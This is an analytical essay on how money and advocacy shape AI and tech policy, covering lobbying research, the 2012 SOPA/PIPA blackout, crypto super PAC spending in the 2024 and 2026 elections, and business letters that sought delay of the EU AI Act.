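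The side that spent more on lobbying got its preferred outcome on 52 percent of the 64 issues where the researchers could compare spending. The side that gave more in campaign contributions got its preferred outcome 47 percent of the time. Neither result is statistically different from 50 percent, though a sample of only 64 issues could have missed a modest advantage for the side that spent more. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

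Defending existing policy was a much better predictor of success. After four years, policy had not changed on about six issues in ten. A group that wants a new law has to get legislators' attention, keep its allies together and win at every stage, while its opponents need to stop it only once. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot.

In the fight over preemption, the AI companies that want Congress to override state laws are the ones seeking change, because those laws remain in force if Congress does nothing. Advocates of federal safety rules also need Congress to act, since companies that would prefer no federal rules get what they want if it doesn't. Each camp therefore has somewhat less to fear from the other's budget, but a national framework will be hard to obtain quickly through political spending.

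Baumgartner and colleagues still think having more money is better than having less, and they offer several reasons why its influence is hard to see. Groups spend more when they expect a hard fight, which makes large budgets look ineffective. Opponents also respond. The Chamber of Commerce spent $31 million on lobbying in 2006, but an issue that unites all of American business usually also mobilizes labor unions, consumer groups and environmentalists. Existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, so a rich industry may be defending what it won years ago.

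That last point applies less to AI, because most AI laws are recent. A company that influences the first version of a rule might benefit for a long time, because later challengers will have to overcome the advantage of existing policy. This could justify heavy spending now even if the chance of success is modest.

The sample also predates super PACs. It probably includes too few court cases and narrow regulatory disputes, because the researchers interviewed lobbyists who dealt mainly with Congress. Much American AI policy now comes from contracts, export controls and executive orders. An official who can act alone avoids many of the obstacles that protect existing policy in Congress, so money or personal access may matter more in those decisions.

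### A return of 22,000 percent

In 2004 Congress let American multinationals pay 5.25 percent tax, instead of the usual 35 percent, on profits brought home from abroad for one year. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) used companies' audited tax disclosures to compare the savings with the cost of lobbying. It estimated that firms that had lobbied for the break saved more than $220 for each dollar they spent on lobbying, a return of 22,000 percent.

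Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009) reproduces a Kansas City newspaper's report that 93 companies spent a total of about $283 million and saved more than $62 billion. The drugmaker Eli Lilly reported spending $8.52 million and saved over $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

The calculation attributes all of the savings to lobbying. But some companies might have received the tax break without lobbying, and a company that spent nothing could use it too once it became law. If Congress had a 75 percent chance of passing the break anyway, lobbying accounts for at most a quarter of the benefit. Companies also can't use the average to predict what their next dollar of lobbying will earn. Eli Lilly, for example, would not have saved another $2 billion by spending another $8.52 million.

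Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, studied the same tax break with a statistical method designed to separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between companies. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings. This return is still very large, but it is about a seventh of the earlier estimate.

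Both estimates come from a campaign that succeeded, so they leave out companies that lobbied for tax breaks that never passed. If, hypothetically, nine campaigns of the same size failed for each one that earned $220 per dollar, the average return across all ten would be $22 per dollar. Failures are common. Citizens for Tax Justice, an advocacy group that opposed the 2004 tax break, reported that a coalition of mostly high-tech companies later lobbied for months for a second one and then suspended its campaign. The coalition had the support of many large companies and well-connected lobbyists, and the 2004 break as a precedent.

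Stephen Mazza, who co-wrote the study with Raquel Alexander, told the Monitor that nobody knew whether such a return was normal, because the direct benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate. Alexander was surprised enough to check the arithmetic about twenty times, according to an interview carried by WFIT (2012). According to the same report, some companies probably lose money on lobbying.

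The tax break was unusual because each company could state its benefit in dollars. An AI company that gets a softer reporting rule can't look up what it saved, and it may end up worse off if the weaker rule leads to an accident and then to a harsher law. Multiplying Anthropic's or OpenAI's lobbying budget by 220 therefore doesn't give a valid estimate of its return.

### Allies who want the same thing

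Money predicted so little in the 98 issues partly because rich and poor groups were often on the same side. Baumgartner and his co-authors compared each group's lobbying budget with the combined budget of its allies and found a correlation of only 0.17, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell perfectly together. Everyone on a side gets the same result, so a poor group with rich allies wins or loses with them.

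Rich companies have good reasons to seek such partners, because a coalition of only wealthy firms looks self-interested and may alarm their rivals. When Microsoft invites small companies to sign a letter, its request appears to help others too, though officials may still notice who wrote the letter. Microsoft could not easily create that impression by hiring another lobbyist.

A broad coalition also has to agree on what to ask for. The Chamber of Commerce can take a strong position only where it won't alienate many of its members, and organizers of open letters have the same difficulty. Each new signer may object to a sentence, so a letter that 200 companies have agreed on may ask for little that a legislator could put into a bill.

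Allies inside government may matter more than size or money. About 40 percent of the advocates in the study were government officials. Support from committee leaders and senior officials in government departments had a small but statistically significant association with success, while lobbying budgets did not. Some of these officials probably joined causes that were already likely to win. Even so, persuading one committee chair to adopt a letter's request could easily be more valuable than adding 50 signatures.

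In the study, members of a side need not coordinate, so these results concern shared goals, not the effect of publishing a letter together. To estimate what a particular letter adds, it helps to ask what an official should conclude from who signed it.

### What a signature tells a lawmaker

Suppose AI companies publish a letter warning of a danger. Before reading it, a lawmaker thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the danger is real. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

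Suppose first that the companies give up little by signing. They would sign with a probability of 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not, perhaps because the letter brings good publicity either way. In 1,000 situations like this one, the danger would be real in 300, and the companies would sign in 240 of them. They would also sign in 420 of the 700 where it was not real. The danger would therefore be real in 240 of the 660 situations with a letter, so the lawmaker who sees one should raise the estimate from 30 percent to only 36 percent.

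Now suppose signing hurts the companies, because the letter asks for a rule that would delay their products. They would sign with a probability of 0.4 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. In the same 1,000 situations, they would sign 120 letters when the danger was real and 35 when it was not, so a letter should raise the lawmaker's estimate of the probability that the danger is real to 77 percent. The companies are less likely to sign in either case than before, but a letter is much stronger evidence when it appears.

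The second letter is a costly signal, but that makes it more credible only if it deters people who don't believe what they are saying. If strict rules would suit incumbents, as critics argue, a company might sign fairly often even when the danger was not real. If the probability of that is 0.3 instead of 0.05, the lawmaker's estimate falls back to 36 percent, the same as for the first letter. Much of the argument over whether to trust such warnings is about how high this probability is.

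More signatures help only if they add independent evidence. If the lawmaker starts at 30 percent, it would take seven or eight letters that demand little of their signers, each from people who decided independently, to be as persuasive as the single letter that demands a lot. If 50 companies sign because their largest supplier asked them to, their signatures amount to far fewer than 50 independent opinions.

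The signers must also be able to tell whether the danger is real. Employees who risk their careers to sign a warning are probably sincere, but if they would be equally worried either way, their letter would leave the lawmaker's estimate at 30 percent. Evidence such as test results that outsiders can check would change the estimate. Companies that want officials to believe a warning should therefore publish their findings along with the signers' names.

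The same reasoning applies to political spending. A donation of $40 million can show a lawmaker how much the donor wants a policy, but not whether the policy is good. A company will also spend heavily if it expects to profit from weaker rules, or if it expects strict rules to hold back its competitors.

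## Two earlier campaigns: the 2012 website blackout and crypto election spending

In January 2012, websites turned their users against two copyright bills, and congressional leaders shelved both within two days. Cryptocurrency companies instead spent heavily on the 2024 elections. In 2025 they got a law they wanted, but in 2026 they lost the most expensive race they had ever entered.

### What the copyright bills would have done

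The Senate's PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) and the House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), both introduced in 2011, targeted foreign websites that offered pirated films, music and goods. American courts can't easily shut down a site abroad, so the bills would have cut it off from American users and money. According to the Congressional Research Service (2012), PIPA would have let the Attorney General get a court order against a site's domain name and serve it on American companies. Those companies would have had to block access to the site or stop doing business with it. Copyright holders could have sued too.

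CDT's *The Stop Online Piracy Act*, an analysis by a digital rights group, describes the equivalent duties in the House bill. Internet providers would have had five days to stop their customers from reaching a site, including by blocking its name in the directory computers use to find web addresses. Search engines would have had to remove the site from their results. The group objected that an order could apply even if the site did not intend to encourage piracy.

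Film studios, record companies and the US Chamber of Commerce backed the bills, and supporters estimated that online piracy cost the country at least $100 billion a year. Opponents agreed that piracy was a problem but thought the bills would lead to censorship.

### From a dark web page to a phone call

On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia replaced its English-language pages for 24 hours with a warning about the bills and with links to help readers contact their members of Congress. Reddit also closed. Google stayed open but covered its logo with a black rectangle and linked to a petition. *Online companies win piracy fight* (Fram, 2012) reports the organisers' claim that at least 75,000 websites went dark, though a later academic study put the number at roughly 7,000.

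The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said its protest reached 162 million people and that more than 8 million American readers looked up their representatives' contact details. Lee (2012), in *SOPA protest by the numbers*, presumed that these lookups led to tens or even hundreds of thousands of calls, but nobody counted them. Google collected 7 million signatures, and users of the classified-advertising site Craigslist made about 30,000 calls.

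ProPublica, a news organisation, was keeping a public list of where each member of Congress stood. Its count changed sharply in a day.

| Position on the bills | Start of 18 January | Early 19 January |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | not yet a category | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

Most of the new opponents had not taken a public position before, so they could oppose the bills without breaking a promise. At least 19 senators declared their opposition that day, including seven who had co-sponsored the bill. ProPublica found nobody who came out in favor.

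Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, had insisted earlier that week that a vote on PIPA would go ahead, according to The Washington Times (2012). On Friday 20 January he postponed it "in light of recent events". The chairman of the House Judiciary Committee put off SOPA the same day "until there is wider agreement on a solution", as MPR News' *Senate leader Reid postpones vote on anti-piracy bill* (2012) reports. Congress never took up either bill again.

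### How much the blackout added

SOPA had probably stalled before any website went dark. On 14 January the White House (2012) said it would not support legislation that reduced freedom of expression, and it objected to blocking sites through the internet's address directory. The House majority leader, Eric Cantor, had also said he would not bring SOPA to a vote until its sponsors fixed its flaws, according to a colleague's letter quoted in Publishers Weekly.

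PIPA is a better test, because Reid still planned to hold the vote. Only two co-sponsors of either bill had withdrawn before the blackout, and at least six more withdrew that day. Reid had hinted at significant changes to PIPA, according to MapLight, a group that tracks political money. Without the blackout, the Senate would probably have voted on a narrower PIPA that no longer interfered with web addresses. The blackout was much of the reason no bill passed at all.

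The White House objection was partly a result of the same campaign, since it answered petitions with more than 50,000 signatures. Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013), in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, traced the debate through 9,757 online stories over 17 months. For more than a year, technology news sites, advocacy groups and individual experts did most of the campaigning and turned an argument about piracy and jobs into one about censorship. Large companies and communities such as Google, Reddit and Wikipedia joined in late 2011, and the general public joined only in the final week. A company would find the blackout easier to copy than the year of argument that preceded it.

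### Money on both sides

Whether the internet companies were outspent depends on which spending is compared. Fram's report for the Associated Press described them as "outspent but hardly outgunned". Fortune's *The secret behind the SOPA defeat* (2012) quotes Lee Drutman of the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, who called the David and Goliath story "mostly a myth". Drutman noted that Google had spent $7.1 million on lobbying in nine months, while the film studios' association had spent $1.3 million.

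| Measure | Supporters of the bills | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Biggest lobbying spender on the bills | Comcast, over $5 million | Google, about $4 million |
| Total lobbying, on all issues, by groups that lobbied on PIPA | at least $64 million | at least $12.8 million |
| Donations to sitting senators over six years | $14.4 million | $2.0 million |
| Lobbyists working for the industry at the end of 2011 | 241 (big media firms) | 246 (internet firms) |

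The first row comes from CNNMoney's *SOPA and PIPA attract huge lobbying on both sides* (2012), the second from ThinkProgress' *CHART*, the third from MapLight and the last from Fortune. None of these figures is exact, because companies often report several issues together and need not disclose which side they took. For example, CNNMoney listed Visa as a supporter, while ThinkProgress listed it as an opponent.

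The bills' supporters had more money on most measures, but the opponents also had money. The opponents' lobbyists could explain the technical objections to officials while the public pressured them. Fortune drew attention to the lobbying but still called popular anger the immediate cause of the defeat.

### What attention did to donations

The blackout also let researchers test whether political money matters less when the public is watching. In *Does Public Attention Reduce the Influence of Interest Groups?*, Matter and Stutzer (2016) collected 598 public statements that members of Congress made about the bills. For each of 534 members, they compared donations from the copyright industry over the previous year with those from technology companies.

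Their theory treats a position as a trade between donors and voters:

*S = βΔc + ρΔv − o*

Here *S* is the electoral support a legislator gains by taking a position. *Δc* is the resulting change in donations, and *β* converts those dollars into electoral support. *Δv* is the number of votes the position would gain or lose if every voter knew about it, and *ρ* is the probability that a voter knows. *o* is what the legislator gives up by speaking up, such as time to spend on something else.

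Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislator who supports a bill receives donations worth 500 votes but would lose 20,000 votes if every voter knew of that support. Ignoring any drawbacks of speaking up, the legislator gains by supporting the bill as long as fewer than 2.5 percent of voters find out. A blackout can push awareness past that point in an afternoon, so that supporting the bill loses more votes than the donations bring in.

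The statements fit this theory. Before the blackout, a member who had received about $30,000 more from the copyright industry, relative to technology companies, was about 6 percentage points more likely to support the bills publicly, a sizable difference when only 13 percent of members supported them. After the blackout, the link almost disappeared. By then 205 members had publicly opposed the bills, and members with copyright money were about as likely to oppose them as anyone else.

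Matter and Stutzer controlled for party, state and the local importance of each industry, but they could not rule out that donors had chosen members who already agreed with them. If those members had held firm beliefs, however, the link between donations and support should have survived the blackout. It did not, so their support was apparently shallow, whether or not donations had produced it.

### Why it worked

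The protesters asked only that Congress stop two bills. They did not have to agree on a better copyright law, and a lawmaker could satisfy them by doing nothing. Benkler and colleagues point out that Congress offers many places to block a proposal, and they doubt that the same method would work as well in other debates. The study of 98 lobbying issues supports their caution, since it found that existing policy usually survives.

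The websites also had very large audiences who stood to lose something they used every day. The bills offered the average person nothing obvious in return, and neither party had made them a test of loyalty, so members of both could switch sides. Wikipedia was especially credible because it is a nonprofit and more than 2,000 of its contributors had taken part in the decision to join the blackout, while Google had a commercial interest in the result.

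AI companies could probably rally their users to help stop an unpopular bill that threatened access to chatbots. Using a blackout to win federal preemption or an international pacing agreement would be much harder, because users would have to support a particular new policy through months of negotiation.

### Fairshake and the defeat of Sherrod Brown

Cryptocurrency companies faced hostile regulators and wanted laws written for their industry. Their main super PAC, Fairshake, gets most of its money from the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By late September 2024, Fairshake and two affiliated super PACs had spent $120 million on that year's elections, according to Moore (2024). Only the main super PACs behind the two presidential candidates had spent more. The crypto groups supported both Republicans and Democrats.

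Their largest target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was skeptical of crypto. One affiliate, Defend American Jobs, spent about $40.1 million supporting his Republican challenger, Bernie Moreno, according to Common Dreams. Moreno won, and the affiliate said of Brown that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate", according to Fortune (2024).

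That claim is possible but unproven. Brown lost by about 206,000 votes, or 3.6 percentage points. The television study found that each extra vote in a Senate race cost roughly $200. At that rate, $40 million would gain 200,000 votes, more than enough to decide the race if all of them switched from Brown. But the estimate comes from ordinary advertising advantages, and the last $10 million in a saturated state surely persuades fewer people than the first. Donald Trump also carried Ohio by about 11 points on the same day, so any Democrat would have struggled there.

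### Who gets credit for the GENIUS Act

In July 2025, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins. These are digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep them worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar. The act requires issuers to back their tokens with safe assets. The industry wanted the law because clear rules would make banks and businesses more willing to use stablecoins.

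*Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) connects the law to the election money, which it says helped elect dozens of crypto-friendly lawmakers who later passed it. The Senate vote gives this some support. Republicans held 53 seats, short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and the bill passed 68 to 30 with 18 Democratic votes. Some of those Democrats had benefited from crypto spending, and others had just seen Brown lose his seat after the industry spent against him.

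There are good reasons to give the money less credit. Trump supported the industry, and his party controlled both chambers. Even if Brown had kept his seat, Republicans would have had a majority and he would have lost the committee chairmanship. In May 2024, before the election, 71 House Democrats had also voted for a broader crypto bill, although Fairshake was already active and may have influenced some of them.

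The election result probably mattered most, and crypto money played only a small part in deciding it. The money most likely contributed by making some Democratic senators more willing to vote yes. That could have been decisive, because the bill would have failed without Democratic votes.

Crypto election spending faced a harder test in September 2026, when Senate Democrats blocked the Clarity Act from advancing. The bill would have created a wider regulatory framework for digital assets. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) puts the war chest of Fairshake and its allies at roughly $260 million. The election was only weeks away, so any fear of that money among lawmakers should have been at its strongest.

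By that time crypto had become a more public and partisan issue. The industry had grown close to Trump, and some progressives had won Democratic primaries by attacking their opponents' crypto ties. Under Matter and Stutzer's theory, donations should have less influence in such conditions. The Clarity Act was also a larger bill with more to object to, so attention may not be the whole explanation.

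### How safe bets inflate a win rate

Fairshake claimed that it backed the winner in 91 percent of its 2024 races and presented this as evidence of what voters wanted. After the 2026 midterms, a spokesman reported 86 wins in 93 races, or about 92 percent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), the technology writer Molly White sorted the 2026 races by how likely Fairshake's candidate had been to win.

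| Type of race | Wins | Races | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| All races in White's count | 84 | 92 | 91% |

The favorites made up four-fifths of the total, so Fairshake could have lost every competitive race and still reported a win rate of 80 percent. If a coin toss had decided each competitive race, it would on average have won nine of them, for an overall rate of 90 percent. Fairshake actually won ten of the competitive races.

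About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to support candidates who lost. Measuring by dollars gives more weight to the races the organisation cared about, but one contest dominates the total. Brown ran again in Ohio in 2026 and won a special election against the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, although crypto groups spent more than $40 million to support Husted and another $24 million to oppose Brown. White (2026) calculates in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the industry had never spent so much on a single race, and that no other race in 2026 received a quarter as much.

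Brown was the Democratic candidate in both Ohio elections. Crypto groups spent about 60 percent more in 2026 than in 2024, but this time Brown won. He had a different opponent, and a national swing to the Democrats probably mattered more than the advertising, just as the Republican advantage had helped Moreno in 2024. The money may still have reduced Brown's margin.

Fairshake did better in primaries, as one would expect from the research on advertising. Of the $48.5 million that crypto groups put into competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million backed the side that won. For example, they helped Andy Barr win the Republican Senate nomination in Kentucky. But they also spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Democratic Senate primary, and she won both the primary and the general election.

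Backing likely winners can still buy access, and White thinks the crypto groups also do it to reward loyalty. Fairshake's one win in a competitive general election, in Nebraska, served a similar purpose. Fairshake spent about $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent who had spoken favorably of crypto, which helped Pete Ricketts, a Republican on the Banking Committee who had voted for the Clarity Act.

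### Making lawmakers afraid

Fairshake also relies on fear. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, said in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". According to the deterrence theory, a super PAC that publicly defeats one opponent can win many other politicians' votes without spending on their races.

Suppose a senator thinks that voting against a bill backed by a super PAC carries a 10 percent chance of being attacked by it, and that an attack would raise the risk of losing the next election by 20 percentage points. Voting no then adds 2 points to that risk. A senator who doesn't care much about the bill may decide that opposing it isn't worth even this small increase. If 30 senators reason the same way, the super PAC can influence all of them with enough money to attack three.

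A public defeat weakens a super PAC's threat even if the group still has its money. With these invented numbers, if Brown's victory persuades the senator that an attack would add only 5 points to the risk, voting no adds just half a point, a quarter of what it added before. White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake.

The threat also weakens when many lawmakers oppose the industry together, because even a rich super PAC can't spend $64 million against each of them. This may have helped the Democrats who blocked the Clarity Act.

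Even after Ohio, a sensible senator would see attacks as a threat. Brown spent two years out of office after the first attack and returned in a very good year for Democrats. A senator in a close race in a bad year could still lose to a well-funded campaign. Fairshake has kept up the pressure. Its spokesman said after the election that new and current members would "have a choice: protect consumers and American jobs or fight progress".

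Brown also returned to the Senate with no obligation to the industry, and the new Democratic majorities may investigate the industry's ties to Trump. The AI groups that copied Fairshake's model did so after its success in 2024, before anyone had seen the consequences of a failed attack. They may find the threat of spending most useful against lawmakers in safe seats. Those lawmakers have little to fear from a general election, but a few million dollars spent against them in a primary could still end their careers.

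## European companies' letters asking for delay of the AI Act

Companies that wanted to delay the European Union's AI Act relied on letters, meetings and full-time lobbyists, because they could not use a super PAC to threaten the officials who would decide. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can propose changes to such a law, and its members do not run for their posts in a public election. The European Parliament and the national governments, which meet in the Council, must then agree on the text. In July 2026 the companies got more time before the rules for high-risk AI systems apply, which was much of what their best-known letter had asked for.

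### What the Act requires

The AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. High-risk systems include those used for decisions such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, allow for human oversight and have each system assessed against the rules, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those in products. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must document them and respect copyright law, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Those duties started on 2 August 2025, but officials could not enforce them against new models until August 2026,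 according to the law firm King & Spalding. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to help them comply.

### Three letters with different requests

On 30 June 2023, in the first letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, about 150 business figures objected to requirements for generative AI that the European Parliament had added to the draft Act on 14 June. The signatories included the chief executives of Siemens and Renault, the three founders of the French AI developer Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. They wanted legislators to revise the draft to state only broad principles and leave the details to an expert regulator. They accepted that developers should have to test new models for safety and label AI-generated content.

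Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, replied that the signers had not read the text carefully and had reacted "on the stimulus of a few who have a vested interest", according to The Next Web's *European companies hate the EU’s new AI rules* (2023). Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that the Commission was angry too. The final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models but reserved the heaviest for the most capable ones. The French, German and Italian governments had pushed for self-regulation in autumn 2023, and they probably influenced this compromise more than the letter did.

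Meta coordinated the second letter and ran it as an advertisement in the Financial Times on 19 September 2024, according to Bicheno (2024), in *Meta, Ericsson, and many others sign open letter to EU*. The letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, lists about 50 signatories, including Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Spotify, SAP and Ericsson. The signatories wanted data protection authorities to make "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" that would let companies train AI on European data, but they did not ask for a delay of the AI Act.

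The Commission replied that it was stepping up its support for AI innovation. It also said the next justice commissioner would be expected to make data protection law respond to both commercial and law enforcement needs, according to OODA Loop's *Meta to European Union*. This reply was friendlier than the one in 2023 but promised nothing specific. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by a German group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, says that at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. If so, the letter had less independent support than the number of supporters suggested.

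The third letter, published on 3 July 2025, did ask the Commission to propose a delay, a two-year "clock-stop" for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The signatories argued that companies could not prepare properly while guidelines and standards were unfinished, and that officials could use the time to simplify the rules. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, organised the letter. Nearly 50 chief executives signed at first, and the list later grew to 58 names, 20 of them also on the 2023 letter. The heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies signed, as did Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch.

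Two days earlier, a group of founders and investors had also called for a pause until the law was clearer (MLex, *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act*, 2025). The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*, on behalf of small technology firms, asked to delay only the high-risk duties, which was closer to what eventually happened.

### From refusal to postponement

The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said "there is no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). He pointed out that the deadlines were set by a law, which the Commission could not suspend by itself.

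But the refusal left some room for a delay. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), Regnier also promised to take industry's concerns seriously and mentioned an "omnibus", a law that amends several others at once, due later that year. A reporter said that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had told Politico earlier that week that the Commission would decide whether to pause the Act once it knew when the standards would be ready. Regnier did not contradict her. RCR Wireless News' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* reported that she planned to decide by the end of August.

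The duties for general-purpose models started on schedule that August. On 19 November 2025 the Commission published its Digital Omnibus, which proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The Parliament adopted its own amendments in March 2026. Its talks with the governments broke down in late April, but the two sides reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of negotiation, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

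The table compares the July 2025 letter with the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Subject | Request in July 2025 | Result in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Two-year pause | 16-month delay, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Two-year pause | 12-month delay, to 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Two-year pause | No delay |
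| Simpler rules | Yes, without details | Softer duty to train staff in AI, simpler registration, concessions for smaller companies |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Not mentioned | Four extra months for systems already on sale, to 2 December 2026 |
| Prohibited uses | Not mentioned | New bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent |

Mistral, which develops general-purpose models, therefore gained less than signers whose products contain high-risk AI.

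Some companies may gain more than 16 months from the delay. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, the system is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption is less useful for software that changes often, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

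This amendment gave Meta little of what it requested in 2024. It lets more companies use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. That is far narrower than a general permission to train on European data. The Commission proposed broader changes to data protection law in a separate part of the November package.

### Unfinished standards

Companies had a practical reason to want more time, because the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were late in writing the harmonised standards for the Act. The Act requires things like human oversight and good data, but not in enough detail for an engineer to know when a system complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards turn these requirements into technical specifications that companies can use to demonstrate compliance.

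In October 2025 the two bodies allowed themselves to skip the final vote on a standard if an earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure". They still did not adopt one of the most important standards, on quality management, until 12 July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was ten weeks after the original deadline for complying with the rules the standard explains.

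Legislators attributed the delay to missing standards and guidance, and to the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the Act. These reasons fit what the EU did, though official reasons can hide others. The EU gave more time to providers of high-risk systems, who lacked their standards, but not to developers of general-purpose models, who had their code of practice three weeks before their duties began. The chief executives had asked for both delays, so if their letter had been decisive, the EU would probably have given developers of general-purpose models at least some relief.

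However, the EU didn't have to respond to late standards with a 16-month delay. Companies can comply without a standard, though this is more expensive and legally riskier. Late standards also don't explain why the EU softened the duty to train staff.

### Governments, Draghi and Washington

Some governments had wanted a delay before the chief executives wrote. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had floated the idea by early June, and Sweden's prime minister had criticised the rollout. The chief executives acknowledged this by welcoming "recent discussions" of a postponement. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the EU had already postponed corporate sustainability rules in the same way. Governments, unlike companies, could also vote on the amendment.

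Governments also influenced the details. AI Law Wiki attributes the special treatment of machinery to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. Makers of machines that contain AI will now mainly follow the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI safety requirements to that law by August 2028.

The Commission had also become more willing to reopen its own laws. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission on Europe's weak competitiveness. According to LobbyControl, the report singled out the AI Act and data protection as targets for deregulation. Meta's letter followed less than two weeks later, and the chief executives cited Draghi in 2025. His report helps explain why the Commission wanted to simplify digital rules, but not why it delayed only some of the Act's duties.

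American pressure explains this delay less well. The large American AI developers had the most to gain from a delay for general-purpose models, but the rules for those models weren't delayed. LobbyControl does report that Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta lobbyist, said in February 2025 that the company would ask President Trump for help whenever it felt that EU rules discriminated against it. Such pressure may have mattered more for a different law. In March 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, postponed a €1 billion fine for Google under that law, reportedly to avoid American retaliation.

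Without the July letter, the Commission would probably still have proposed a delay for high-risk systems. Virkkunen had already said the decision would depend on the standards, the standards were late, and several governments wanted more time. If the chance of a delay was already about 80 percent, the letter could have raised it by at most 20 percentage points. The letter may also have lengthened the delay, or made the request look less self-interested by showing that European car and aircraft makers wanted a delay too, not only American technology firms.

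### Lobbying in Brussels

The letters were a small part of the industry's lobbying. Digital companies and their associations declared spending €97 million on EU lobbying in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Digital Watch Observatory's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* counts 890 full-time technology lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023. In the first six months of 2025, companies reported 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the Parliament, and AI was often on the agenda.

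The largest companies account for much of the total. The 23 biggest spenders in the sector declared €73 million a year in the May 2026 data that LobbyControl used, 58 percent more than in 2020. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. These figures cover lobbying on all EU policy, not just AI, and they are rough because companies report their own spending and officials check little of it. LobbyControl suspects some large companies report too little and found at least 16 entries that looked implausibly high.

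Companies also had good access to the Commission while it was drafting the omnibus. Of the 138 participants in five workshops it held to test its ideas, 114 represented companies and nine represented civil society organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) matches passages of the proposal to earlier requests from technology companies. The Commission might have made some of the changes without those requests.

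Still, lobbying explains the smaller changes, such as simpler registration, better than the letter does. The chief executives didn't propose wording for any clause. They said they had "detailed proposals" ready to discuss with the Commission, and lobbyists usually deliver those.

In a paper for Ireland's presidency of the Council in the second half of 2026, Meta wrote that the omnibus "falls significantly short" and asked for a complete overhaul of the EU's digital rules.

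### The groups that opposed a delay

On 9 July 2025, six days after the chief executives' letter, 52 organisations and experts wrote to three of the same commissioners, according to EDRi's *Open letter* (2025). Amnesty International and the European consumer organisation BEUC were among them. In the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), they asked the Commission to enforce the Act without delaying or reopening it, and to set up the advisory forum that gives civil society a formal role under the Act.

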